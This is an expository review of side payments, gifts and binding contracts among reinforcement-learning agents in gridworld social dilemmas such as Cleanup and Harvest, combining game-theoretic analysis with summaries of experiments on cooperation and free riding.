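# Side payments and cooperation among learning agents in gridworld social dilemmas

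## Costly contributions, selfish learners and the gridworlds used to test them

A side payment is reward that one agent gives another to make a helpful action worth taking. Game theorists studied such payments first, and AI researchers have more recently tested them on programs that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds. In these worlds, an agent often has to clean a river, plant a crop or leave food uneaten before others can prosper. The researchers want to know whether agents that pursue only their own reward will keep doing this work once they can pay each other for it.

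Suppose that planting a bush costs one agent 1 unit of reward and gives its neighbour 3. A selfish agent does not plant, and the pair forgoes a net gain of 2. Now let the neighbour pay the planter an amount p. The planter ends up with p − 1 and the neighbour with 3 − p, so any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both better off, and a payment of 2 leaves each with a gain of 1. The payment only redistributes the gain from planting. The neighbour may still not pay, because once the bush is planted it has its 3 either way.

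A contribution is an action, like planting, that lowers the reward of the agent who takes it and benefits others. A neighbour that benefits from the bush without planting or paying is a free rider. When two neighbours can each plant for the other, each ends with 2 if both plant and 0 if neither does. If only one plants, the planter ends with −1 and the other with 3. This is a social dilemma, because each agent does best by acting selfishly, but all do worse when everyone acts selfishly than when everyone contributes.

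The Prisoner's Dilemma is the textbook case. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) and *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) use the same payoffs for it. In each cell below, the row agent's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

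Defecting gives an agent 1 more than cooperating, whether the other agent cooperates (0 instead of −1) or defects (−2 instead of −3). Cooperating gives the other agent 2 more. This is the planting problem with a smaller benefit, and a payment for cooperating has to lie between 1 and 2 to suit both sides. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. It gives the pair a total of −4, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation.

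### How the agents learn

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, without instructions. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes two broad types of algorithm. Some estimate how much future reward each action will bring and choose the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly to favour actions that turned out well. Both types discount future rewards. A discount factor of 0.99 per step, a common setting, reduces a reward 100 steps away to about 37 percent of its value.

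A Markov game is the formal model of several agents acting step by step in a shared world. It consists of the possible states of the world, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how everyone's actions together change the state, and a separate reward function for each agent. An agent usually sees only part of the map, and it does not know the rules. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point this out about their own games in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, where an agent has to discover by playing that a dirty river stops the food from growing.

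The standard selfish agent in these experiments is the independent learner, which learns only from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the world. Du and colleagues note that every agent's improvement changes the world the others face, so behavior that once earned a high reward may stop doing so for reasons the learner cannot detect. An independent learner also receives a payment only as a number added to its reward, not as part of a bargain. If the payment arrives promptly and reliably after cleaning, the agent will tend to clean more. If it arrives at random or stops, the agent will adjust to that too.

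### Cleanup

Most of the evidence comes from two gridworlds. In the first, from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), five agents share a grid with an apple field in one place and a river in another. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives a positive reward. Waste collects in the river, and as it builds up, the rate of apple growth falls linearly to zero. Each episode starts with the waste just past the point where growth stops, so there is nothing to eat until an agent walks to the river and clears waste with a cleaning beam. Apples then appear in the field, away from the agent that cleaned.

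Hughes and colleagues let new waste appear with probability 0.5 at every step until it covers 40 percent of the river, so agents have to keep cleaning. Yang and colleagues published the numbers for smaller maps, including a 10-by-10 grid where the chance of an apple appearing is 0.3 when the river is clean, 0.15 when waste covers 20 percent of it, and zero at 40 percent.

Later versions share the name Cleanup and the basic idea, but they differ enough that their returns are hardly comparable. Hughes and colleagues gave every agent a second beam for fining others, which takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Yang and colleagues switched off the beam that lets agents attack each other, and fixed every agent facing upwards so that it could not stand among the apples and clean from a distance. Christoffersen and colleagues replaced the picture of the map with a short list of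 facts, such as the positions of the nearest apple and the nearest piece of waste. The version in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast reimplementations, has seven agents that each see an 11-by-11 window, and adds no pollution for the first 50 steps.

### Harvest

Harvest is a year older and comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, by Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017). It has apples worth 1 each, but no river and no cleaning. An eaten apple is more likely to grow back when more uneaten apples remain nearby. If none remain, it can't grow back until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the map resets.

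The table gives the chance per step that an apple regrows in the 2017 game, the version Hughes and colleagues used in 2018, and the version Guo and colleagues released in 2025.

| Apples within two squares | 2017 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

At these chances, a spot in the 2025 version with three apples nearby refills after 40 steps on average. A spot with one apple nearby takes 1,000 steps, the length of a whole episode of the original game. A patch that agents have eaten down to its last apple or two is therefore effectively lost.

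The 2017 agents could also fire a "time-out beam" that removed another agent from play for 25 steps. Hughes and colleagues replaced the beam with fines, and Christoffersen and colleagues allowed no punishment in Harvest.

### What a contribution costs

Agents contribute in Cleanup by clearing waste, and in Harvest by leaving an apple unpicked when few other apples are nearby. Hughes and colleagues class Cleanup as a public goods dilemma, in which someone must give up something to provide a resource that everyone shares, and Harvest as a commons dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to use up a resource that already exists.

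The cost is rarely an explicit charge. Christoffersen and colleagues describe removing waste as "costless, but also rewardless", and strictly that is right, since the game deducts nothing. What the cleaner loses is eating time. Every step at the river is a step away from the apples, and other agents eat the apples that its work produced. (Some games do charge directly: in Escape Room, a small game about a lever and a door, the agent that pulls the lever loses 1. Allelopathic Harvest, a third gridworld, turns on planting.)

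An agent that cleans loses time it could spend eating apples, so how much it gives up depends on the state of the game. An episode of the original Cleanup starts with no apples, so an agent that cleans then gives up nothing. After agents have cleaned well for a while, the field is full of apples and an agent gives up much more by cleaning. A fixed payment per piece of waste can therefore be more than enough early on and too little once cooperation has begun to work.

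Restraint in Harvest involves a simpler sacrifice, one apple, but brings a worse return. This is clear in *HarvestPatch*, the variant in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), where apples grow in separate patches and a patch never regrows once its last apple is eaten. Eating the last apple gives an agent a certain, immediate reward of 1, while sparing it brings a reward only after regrowth, and only if every other agent spares it too. Side payments are also harder to target in Harvest because an uneaten apple could be the result of restraint or of no agent having walked past, whereas a cleaning beam is visible.

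### Why independent learners fail

Cooperating in a gridworld takes a whole policy rather than the single move it takes in a two-by-two matrix game, so researchers have to demonstrate that a gridworld poses a social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues do so by training some policies to cooperate and others to defect, then comparing average payoffs in groups with different numbers of each. A game counts as a social dilemma if it meets three conditions. Full cooperation must yield more than full defection, and a cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. Defecting must also yield more than cooperating when few others cooperate ("fear"), when many do ("greed"), or in both cases, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

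Guo and colleagues ran this test on their versions of the games and found a different reason to defect in each. Their Clean Up shows greed, because apples grow only if at least three agents clean, but once enough agents are cleaning, an agent does best by harvesting in the field. Their open-map Harvest shows fear, because a single defector that eats the last apples hurts everyone badly, and restraint is no longer worthwhile when one is present.

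The effect on learning is severe. When Guo and colleagues trained independent learners on their individual rewards, the mean return was 0 in Clean Up and 67 in open Harvest. When all agents received one common reward instead, the mean returns were 970 and 420, so the same algorithm can learn to play well. A common reward is not much of a remedy, though, because it removes the selfishness that caused the problem, and Yang and colleagues remark that self-interested parties may not adopt one.

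The three-cleaner threshold helps explain that zero. If an agent happens to clean while the six others wander, no one gets any apples, so the agent has no reward from which to learn that cleaning is useful. If enough others happen to clean, it can learn instead that going to the apple field brings reward.

Groups fail more slowly in Harvest, and Perolat and colleagues recorded how. A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably, so the algorithm was capable of learning restraint. Groups went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents moved clumsily, left plenty of apples unpicked, and collected close to the most they ever would. Then they became good at finding apples, and the total harvest fell. At its lowest, the group collected less than half of what it had gathered when its members moved at random, and the apples were gone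 about 500 steps into an episode. The harvest recovered after about episode 1,500, but self-restraint contributed little. Agents had learned to knock each other out with the time-out beam, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment. With the beam disabled, agents frequently ran out of apples before the episode ended.

Selfish learners do not always fail. On the small maps of Yang and colleagues, with only two agents, they learned to clean but wasted part of the gain by competing for the apples. Christoffersen and colleagues found that two agents in Harvest did best when each trained for itself, because the grid was wide enough to keep them out of each other's way. Crowding creates the dilemma, so a payment scheme that succeeds with two agents on a roomy map may have had little of a dilemma to solve.

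### What form a payment takes, and where the reward comes from

Researchers have tried many payment schemes, and the planting example shows how the main ones differ. In the simplest, called a gift, the neighbour may give the planter 2 at any moment, without a prior promise or any conditions, and may stop giving at any time. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) added gifts to the actions an agent can take, alongside moving and eating.

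An incentive function is a learned rule that sets how much an agent pays others for their actions. The neighbour's rule might give 2 when its input shows a planting and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues use a neural network for the rule, separate from the one that chooses the agent's moves. Its inputs are the agent's own observation and everyone else's actions. The recipient cannot refuse the payment, but the payer has not committed to keep paying, and further training can reduce the rate to zero.

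In a contract, the agents agree before play on a rule for transferring reward, which the environment then enforces. In Christoffersen and colleagues' version, one agent proposes the contract, any other agent can veto it, and once it is accepted, no agent can withhold a transfer. The planter can still choose not to plant, but then it receives no transfer.

A share gives one agent a fixed fraction of another's reward, whatever the recipient does. If the planter receives half of its neighbour's reward, a bush that yields 3 brings the planter 1.5, or 0.5 after its cost of 1. Any fraction above a third would leave the planter with a net gain. Guo and colleagues test a mutual version, "reward exchange", in which every agent keeps the same proportion of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. The experimenter sets the proportion, and no agent can withdraw.

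Researchers use these names inconsistently. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses "gifting" for a scheme in which an agent divides its reward at each step into fractions, one for itself and one for each other agent. This is closer to a share, except that the fractions change as the agents' relationships change.

Payments of the same form can come from different sources. In a zero-sum transfer, the recipient gains exactly what the sender loses, so the total reward across all agents stays the same, as *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) explains. Added reward goes to the recipient without reducing the sender's own reward. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) includes one kind of gift for which the sender takes an equal penalty, and another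 that draws on a fixed allowance, which refills every episode and which the sender could not have kept.

Yang and colleagues also use added reward. The recipient's reward rises by the full payment, but the sender's policy, which chooses its moves, pays nothing. The cost appears only in the objective that trains the sender's incentive function, where it is multiplied by a small coefficient. In their Cleanup runs the coefficient was 0.0001, so a payment of 2 counted as a cost of 0.0002 against the apples it might bring in. They argue that the part of the agent that gives incentives should bear their cost, and they report that too large a coefficient drives payments to zero before any agent has learned what they are for. That may be a good reason for the design, but it leaves open whether an agent would pay that much if the full amount came out of its own reward.

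The source of the payment also affects how total reward should be calculated. A zero-sum payment of 2 for one planting leaves the planter and its neighbour with 1 each, for a total of 2. If the same payment is added reward, the planter has 1 and the neighbour keeps its full 3, so the total is 4, although the bush produced no more than before. Two agents that never planted anything could reach a high total just by paying each other with added reward. When payments are added reward, the total should therefore include only rewards from the game itself.

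### Measuring cooperation

Collective return is the sum of all agents' rewards over an episode. Perolat and colleagues divide it by the number of steps. Because one total leaves out so much, they also introduced measures of equality, sustainability and peace. Peace, which matters only in games with a time-out beam, is the average number of agents in play at each step.

Equality depends on the gaps between agents' individual returns. For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N it is

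E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

Equality is 1 when all agents have the same return. If no return is negative, the minimum for N agents is 1/N, reached when one agent gets everything, so for five agents it is 0.2. In the planting example, a payment of 2 gives an equality of 1, a payment of 1.5 gives 0.75, and a payment of 1, which leaves the neighbour with the whole gain, gives 0.5. Collective return is 2 in all three cases.

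Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that eats steadily through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, while one that strips the map at an even pace in the first 200 steps scores about 100. The measure ignores how much the agents collect, so a group that ate a single apple at step 900 would score 900. Researchers therefore also count contributions directly. Hughes and colleagues count the waste that agents clear in Cleanup. Guo and colleagues count the apples still standing in Harvest, but warn that agents that never eat score very well on this measure.

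Cooperation can break down over the course of training as well as within an episode, so testing whether it lasted requires repeated measurement. Measuring the 2017 Harvest agents only at episode 500 would have shown a thriving orchard and missed its later decline.

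## When a payment changes what a selfish agent should do

The neighbour that harvests a planted bush gains from it whether or not it pays, so a payment changes behaviour only if something makes the neighbour pay. Nothing does when the payment is a one-off gift. In a repeated game, the neighbour may pay to avoid losing later plantings, and a binding promise leaves it no choice.

### A gift made only once

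*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* contains a short proof about the simplest case. Suppose N agents play a game once. Along with its ordinary action, each agent i chooses a gift gᵢ of zero or more, which the other agents split equally. Its payoff is then

(payoff from the game) − gᵢ + (sum of the others' gifts) / (N − 1).

If agent i takes the same action but gives nothing, and everyone else's choices stay fixed, its payoff from the game is the same because that depends only on the actions. It also receives the same gifts, because the others choose theirs at the same time. Its total payoff therefore rises by exactly gᵢ whatever the others do, so giving is strictly worse than keeping.

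No pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which no agent randomises) therefore contains a gift, since the giver could always gain by giving nothing. Without gifts, the payoffs and equilibria are those of the original game. The paper states this result for pure strategies, but it also holds when agents randomise, because an agent never gains by sometimes making a choice that is always worse than another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection therefore remains the only equilibrium. Letting the harvester wait until it has seen the planting does not help either, because a planter that expects no gift does not plant.

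The proof covers only games played once, and the paper notes that repeated play may create new Nash equilibria in which one agent's behavior depends on receiving a gift. Later work has sometimes omitted this limit. Christoffersen and colleagues cite the result for the claim that "gifting cannot change the Nash equilibria of a game" while discussing worlds such as Cleanup, where agents act many times in an episode. An agent that cleans early in an episode can stop later if it has not been paid, which it could not do in a game played once.

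Gifts can also affect learning even if agents stop giving them in equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, which already has a good equilibrium and a bad one, gifts sometimes helped learners reach the good one.

### Paying to keep the planter working

Suppose the planter can plant once per round, and each planting lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the harvester's by 3. After each planting, the harvester decides whether to pay the planter p. If the harvester ever refuses, the planter never plants for it again. Let δ be the discount factor per round.

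By refusing, the harvester saves p now and gives up 3 − p in every later round. Those losses are worth

δ(3 − p) + δ²(3 − p) + … = δ(3 − p) / (1 − δ).

Paying is at least as good as refusing when p is no larger than this sum, which simplifies to p ≤ 3δ. The planter needs p ≥ 1 to cover its cost. The arrangement therefore holds when

1 ≤ p ≤ 3δ.

A payment of 2 needs a discount factor of at least 2/3. The smallest payment the planter would accept, 1, needs only 1/3.

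A round lasts from one planting to the next, which in a gridworld may be many steps. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 40 steps away is worth 66.9 percent of its value, just above the two-thirds that a payment of 2 requires. If the next planting is 41 steps away, the harvester does better by refusing to pay. With a payment of 1, the harvester still does better by paying when the gap is as long as 109 steps. Larger payments are harder to sustain because the harvester saves more by refusing and loses less in later rounds.

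The planter's threat to stop planting is credible because stopping is its best choice if it expects no more payments. Likewise, the harvester's best choice is to stop paying if it expects no more planting. But this also means that never planting and never paying is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, point out more generally that repetition adds cooperative equilibria without removing the ones with poor outcomes. Repetition also adds infinitely many cooperative equilibria, and players may disagree about which they prefer. In the planting game, the harvester prefers p = 1 and the planter prefers p = 3δ.

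Repetition also has to be open-ended. If both sides know which planting is the last, the harvester will refuse to pay for it, so the planter will skip it. The harvester then has nothing to lose by refusing the payment before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Gridworld episodes end, often after a fixed number of steps, but an independent learner that cannot see a clock doesn't know which round is last, so it cannot reason backward from it.

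Learning also weakens the threat. A planter that learns by trial and error gradually plants less when it isn't paid, perhaps over many episodes, rather than carrying out an announced punishment. Meanwhile, the harvester saves p each time it doesn't pay. Payments may therefore stop among learners even when p lies between 1 and 3δ.

Fong and Surti (2009), in *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied repeated payments between two players who discount the future at different rates. They looked for equilibria where no other equilibrium is better for both players. When both players are patient enough, these equilibria involve full cooperation, which the less patient player supports by repeatedly paying the more patient one. When the two differ greatly in patience, full cooperation may no longer give the best equilibrium payoffs, even if it gives the highest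 total in each round.

The punishment also does not have to last forever. In *Infinitely repeated games with public monitoring and monetary transfers*, Goldlücke and Kranz (2012) study players who observe each other imperfectly, through public signals. They prove that a simple class of equilibria can reach every payoff that such players can sustain. These equilibria use "stick-and-carrot" punishments, in which cooperation resumes after a penalty. This is useful when a payment can be missed by accident, because a single missed payment ends all planting in the planting game above. Goldlücke and Kranz have also developed algorithms for computing what players can sustain with transfers in stochastic games, the economists' name for Markov games.

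### Promises the payer cannot withdraw

A binding promise works without patience. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that the agents accept a contract under which a defector must transfer t to a cooperator. If both defect, the two payments cancel. The payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3 + t, −t |
| Agent defects | −t, −3 + t | −2, −2 |

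If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better when −1 > −t. If the other defects, it is better when −3 + t > −2. Both conditions reduce to t > 1. Cooperation is then dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other agent does, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Christoffersen and colleagues use t = 1.5 and point out that both agents would accept the contract, since each expects −1 with it and −2 without it. They also prove a version of this result for Markov games in which every agent can observe everything.

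The transfer changes behavior because it would be due after a defection. Neither agent pays anything while both cooperate. By contrast, a harvester that makes a binding promise of p for each planting has to pay each time, even when both agents cooperate.

### Why binding promises can still end badly

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will agree on payments that bring about the best total result. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; journal version 2005) tests this argument in theory by letting players choose what payments to promise. All players first announce binding promises simultaneously, and a promise can depend on anyone's actions, including the promiser's own. They then see all the promises and play the game.

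Coase's argument holds when only one player's action affects the other, as with a single planter and a single harvester, but it can fail when each player's action affects the other. In Jackson and Wilkie's main example, each of two players can contribute one unit to a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3.

| | Other contributes | Other does not |
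|---|---|---|
| Player contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Player does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises 2 for the other's contribution, both contributing becomes an equilibrium, with a payoff of 2 each. But neither player wants to make that promise if the other does. If the column player has promised 2, the row player can instead promise to pay it slightly more than 1 for every unit that either player contributes. The row player would then receive 2 for contributing but hand back more than 1, so contributing is no longer worthwhile, and it has in effect committed itself not to contribute. The column player now expects to be the only contributor, but it still gains slightly by contributing because the row player's payment more than covers its loss of 1. The row player ends up with almost 3 instead of 2, and the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

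Either player can do this, so each would want at least 3, the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. Jackson and Wilkie call this the solo payoff and prove that, with two players, no outcome that gives either player less can last, because a player could always promise to return whatever the other had promised and then add its own preferred offer. Here the two solo payoffs add up to 6, but the game never yields more than 4 in total. The only equilibria are inefficient, with players choosing their promises at random.

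The result depends on the payoffs. Binding promises can support full cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's second game, where mutual contribution pays 3 each, a lone contributor gets 0 while the other gets 4, and mutual refusal pays 1 each. This is the dilemma of two neighbours who can each plant for the other, with 1 added to every payoff. The solo payoff is 3, the same as each player gets from mutual contribution. The games differ because one neighbour's bush is worth as much whether or not the other has planted, whereas the second unit of the public good is worth less than the first. The usual Prisoner's Dilemma also passes the test, with a solo payoff of −1.

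Commons problems such as Harvest tend to fail this condition. Jackson and Wilkie note that a player does best by using a lot of the common resource while paying others to use little.

Promises of payment can even worsen the outcome of a game that had a good equilibrium. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. The best total, 3, comes when the first driver swerves and gets 1 while the second goes straight and gets 2. If the first driver commits to paying 20 in that case, swerving becomes worse for it than going straight when the other goes straight, so the second driver has to swerve instead. The first driver then gets 2 without paying the 20, the second gets 0, and the total drops to 2.

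Restricting what players may promise removes some of these tricks. In an experiment by Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), each player could promise only to pay the other for cooperating. Players chose the amounts simultaneously and then played an asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma knowing both offers. They cooperated much more often when such payments were possible, but every pair of payments that could support mutual cooperation also left mutual defection as an equilibrium.

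The order of offers may matter too. Jackson and Wilkie argued that it is largely unimportant as long as each player can respond to the other's promises. But *Alternate contracts for side payments*, which analyzed two-player games, concluded that a certain type of efficiency is more common when players take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

Geffner and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, in which players make small pledges over many rounds. In each round, every player may add pledges up to a cap. All pledges then become public, and the players vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with the pledges made so far.

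In one example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0, and this is the only equilibrium. If both choose B, the first player gets 10 and the second gets −3. If they choose differently, each gets −2. With a single round of pledges of unlimited size, the first player has no reason to pledge more than 1 for the joint choice of B. That raises the second player's payoff to −2, which is just enough to make both choosing B an equilibrium but is still worse for the second player than the original 0. If pledges are capped at 1 per round, the first player can instead pledge 1 in each of six rounds, which brings the payoffs from B to 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan, the pledges stop and both play A. This threat is credible because one capped pledge is too small to stop both choosing A from being an equilibrium.

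Geffner and colleagues prove that this works for any finite game with an equilibrium that survives small changes in the payoffs. If the cap is small enough, the players can reach the highest possible total payoff and divide it in any way that leaves everyone strictly better off than in that equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee that players will find such an outcome. They would still have to agree on a division, and Geffner and colleagues suggest a default such as equal shares. Negotiation also takes longer as the cap gets smaller, and learners would have to discover the value of pledges that bring no reward until many rounds later.

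A simpler safeguard is to let any player cancel all the promises before play, but Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic in general because it overrides binding agreements. A simulated environment can provide this option, as with the veto in Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts.

### Several harvesters and one planter

When one agent cleans a river or plants a bush, many others may benefit, and the payers then face a dilemma of their own. If four harvesters replace the single one and each gains 0.75 from a planting, the total benefit is still 3 and the cost is still 1. Each harvester promises to pay some amount if the planter plants, and the planter plants if the promises add up to at least 1.

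If nobody else promises anything, a harvester would have to pay the full 1 for a benefit of 0.75, losing 0.25, so nobody paying is an equilibrium. Each harvester paying 0.25 is also an equilibrium. Every harvester then gains 0.5, and if one withdrew, the promises would fall to 0.75, the planter would stop, and that harvester would get nothing.

Equilibria can also be lopsided, with two harvesters paying 0.5 each and keeping 0.25 while the other two pay nothing and keep the full 0.75. If either payer promised less, the bush would not be planted. The other two free-ride on the payments as well as on the planting. Each harvester would prefer to be one of them, but if three or more refuse to pay, nobody plants.

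Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium even when players can make binding promises to pay each other, so a group that contributes nothing can go on contributing nothing. More efficient outcomes are easier to support than with two players, though. A player can commit to not taking an action by promising to pay each of the others a large sum M if it does. In a two-player game, the other player can cancel this commitment by promising M back. With three players, cancelling it costs 2M, but the player that cancels it would receive only M. Jackson and Wilkie add that the other players can still cancel the commitment if they can act together.

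Learners are likely to find the equilibrium without payments hard to leave. When all promises start at zero, a harvester that promises 0.25 gets no planting, so it learns nothing in favour of promising. A harvester that promises 1 gets the bush planted but takes a net loss. An agreement that binds only if everyone accepts it changes the choice, because a harvester can no longer hope to enjoy the bush without paying. If it knows the other three will accept a contract to pay 0.25 each, it gets 0.5 by accepting and nothing by refusing.

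### Payments between learning algorithms

Jackson and Wilkie's players know the game and calculate what to do, whereas *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies agents that learn. Each player, called an owner, has an agent that runs a no-regret learning algorithm. Over many rounds, the agent's average reward comes to be at least as good as if it had repeated the best single action throughout. Before play, each owner sets a payment policy, which fixes what its agent will pay every other agent for each combination of actions. The agents then play the same game repeatedly, and each payment is deducted from the payer's reward. An owner can't change its policy until the agents have had time to learn, so the payments are binding in practice.

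In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no-regret learners without payments end up defecting. Kolumbus and colleagues describe two mirror-image equilibria with payments. In each, one agent defects and pays the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate. With the usual payoffs, the payer ends up just below −1 and the recipient just above −2. The total is −3, compared with −4 for mutual defection and −2 for mutual cooperation, and the payer takes nearly all of the gain. The payer also promises the maximum payment whenever it cooperates itself, which stops the other agent from buying its cooperation, as in Jackson and Wilkie's example.

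If only one owner pays, it has no reason to aim for mutual cooperation. If its agent cooperated too, it would get −1 from the game and would still have to pay the other agent 1 not to defect, for a total of −2, the same as with no payments. Mutual cooperation is still possible if both owners adopt the rule that a defector pays a cooperator more than 1. Neither owner can then gain by switching to a one-sided payment, because its total would fall from −1 to just below −1.

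Kolumbus and colleagues also prove more generally when paying nothing is unstable, meaning that at least one owner would gain by starting to pay. It is unstable whenever the outcome with the highest total payoff is already an equilibrium but the learners have settled on something worse. The cost per round of steering them to the better equilibrium shrinks towards zero, because an agent that has learned to play its part needs no further payment to keep doing so. If the best outcome isn't an equilibrium, the payments have to continue, and an owner gains by bringing it about only if the total payoff rises by more than the compensation the other players must receive.

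In a two-player game, every equilibrium with payments leaves both players at least as well off as they were without payments. A player who was worse off could return the other's payments and restore the original game. This guarantee fails with more players, because a player may be unable to undo harmful payments between two others.

Side payments can also hurt outsiders. Kolumbus and colleagues studied a two-bidder first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. They let the bidder who values the item more pay the other for bidding zero. The best payment is half what the item is worth to the other bidder. Both bidders gain, and the auctioneer's revenue falls by more than half. In simulations of 100,000 auctions, learning agents bid much as the theory predicted.

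## Gifts chosen as ordinary actions, and what remains when they stop

A gift reduces the giver's reward and commits nobody to anything, so no selfish agent should give one in a game played once. But learners start out acting more or less at random, so they give some gifts before they learn not to. In 2020, Lupu and Precup studied how these gifts affect a group of learners in a gridworld.

### Ten agents and a gifting beam

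Lupu and Precup put ten agents in a version of Harvest with 1,000 steps per episode. Each agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. An agent could tag others out of play with the time-out beam from the 2017 game. It could also fire a gifting beam with the same range, which split a gift worth one apple (a reward of 1) equally among the agents it reached. Agents could not tell each other apart or see each other's choices, so they could not repay whoever had sent them a gift.

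Lupu and Precup compared three rules for gifts.

| Rule | Cost to the giver | Limit on giving |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 per gift, if anyone is in range | None |
| Fixed budget | None | 40 gifts per episode |
| Refilled budget | None | 1 gift for every 2 apples eaten |

Only the zero-sum rule takes the gift out of the giver's own reward. A gift from a budget adds to the agents' total reward. The giver can't spend its budget on itself, so it loses only the time it takes to fire the beam. An agent can stop giving at any time under all three rules.

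For about the first 1,000 training episodes, groups did equally well under every gift rule and without gifts. Then the groups without gifts and those with either kind of budgeted gift began to strip the map, and their returns stayed low from roughly episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. Returns in groups with zero-sum gifts dipped only briefly. These groups reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others, which eventually caught up.

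Lupu and Precup count gifts in an agent's return, so gifts could add as much as 40 per agent under the fixed budget. Sustainability, which depends only on when agents eat apples, followed the same pattern as return, so counting gifts does not hide a better harvest in the zero-sum groups or a worse one in the budgeted groups.

### What saved the apples

Agents almost stopped giving under all three rules, which counts against the reading that they kept the orchard alive by giving each other gifts for leaving apples uneaten. The budgeted agents still occasionally fired the gifting beam, but Lupu and Precup explain that these agents were using it to wait once their budget was empty. Lupu and Precup see the decline as a best response, because an agent does better by accepting gifts from others and spending its own time on apples.

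The harvest survived without gifts because agents tagged each other out of play. The orchard could not support all ten agents, and under every rule the average number in play eventually fell to about the same sustainable level. Zero-sum groups reached this level much earlier in training. Perolat and colleagues had seen the harvest recover in the same way in 2017, without any gifts.

Lupu and Precup trace this head start to the way their agents explored. A deep Q-network agent takes a random action with some probability, which in this experiment started at 100 percent and declined steadily. Some of these random actions are gifts, and under the zero-sum rule the agent loses 1 unit of reward for each gift it makes while another agent is in range. The agent can't prevent these random gifts, but it can avoid losing reward to them by tagging whoever stands in front of it, because the tagging and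 gifting beams have the same range.

The zero-sum agents therefore had a reason to learn tagging before apples became scarce. For most of the period when the other groups were overharvesting, the zero-sum agents fired the tagging beam about a quarter as often as agents without gifts and less than half as often as agents with budgets. Yet fewer of them were in play at once, so they must have been hitting more often. When returns began to fall, they already knew how to tag, while the other groups still had to learn.

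On this explanation, much of the benefit came from the giver's loss and little from the recipient's gain. Lupu and Precup did not compare gifting with an action that reduces the agent's own reward by 1 whenever another agent is in range and gives nobody anything. If groups with that action also avoided the collapse, the transfer of reward would be unnecessary.

### What is left of the claim about greed

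Lupu and Precup ran a test to separate restraint from tagging. They took copies of the agents saved at regular intervals during training and let them play without retraining. They blocked both beams by making each agent take its best remaining action, so any difference between the groups would have to come from how the agents moved and ate.

Every group became greedy and never recovered, as expected of selfish agents in Harvest without tagging, but the zero-sum agents became greedy more slowly. Copies of them saved between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 harvested more sustainably than copies from the other groups and sometimes left isolated apples alone. Gifting in the zero-sum groups levelled off for a while as the agents became greedier, and Lupu and Precup believe the agents were using gifts to encourage restraint.

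The results do show a slower decline, but the explanation for it is weak. For gifts to encourage restraint, agents would have to give more to those that had just spared an apple than to those that had just eaten one. Lupu and Precup report how often agents gave, but not what the recipients had been doing. A giver would also have to learn that its gift led to more apples many steps later.

Tagging could also explain the difference, because blocking the beams during the test doesn't remove their effect on training. The zero-sum agents had trained in groups where tagging kept many rivals out of play, so an apple an agent left alone was more likely to be there when it returned. They may have learned some restraint for that reason and lost it later. Training a group with gifts but no tagging would help test this explanation.

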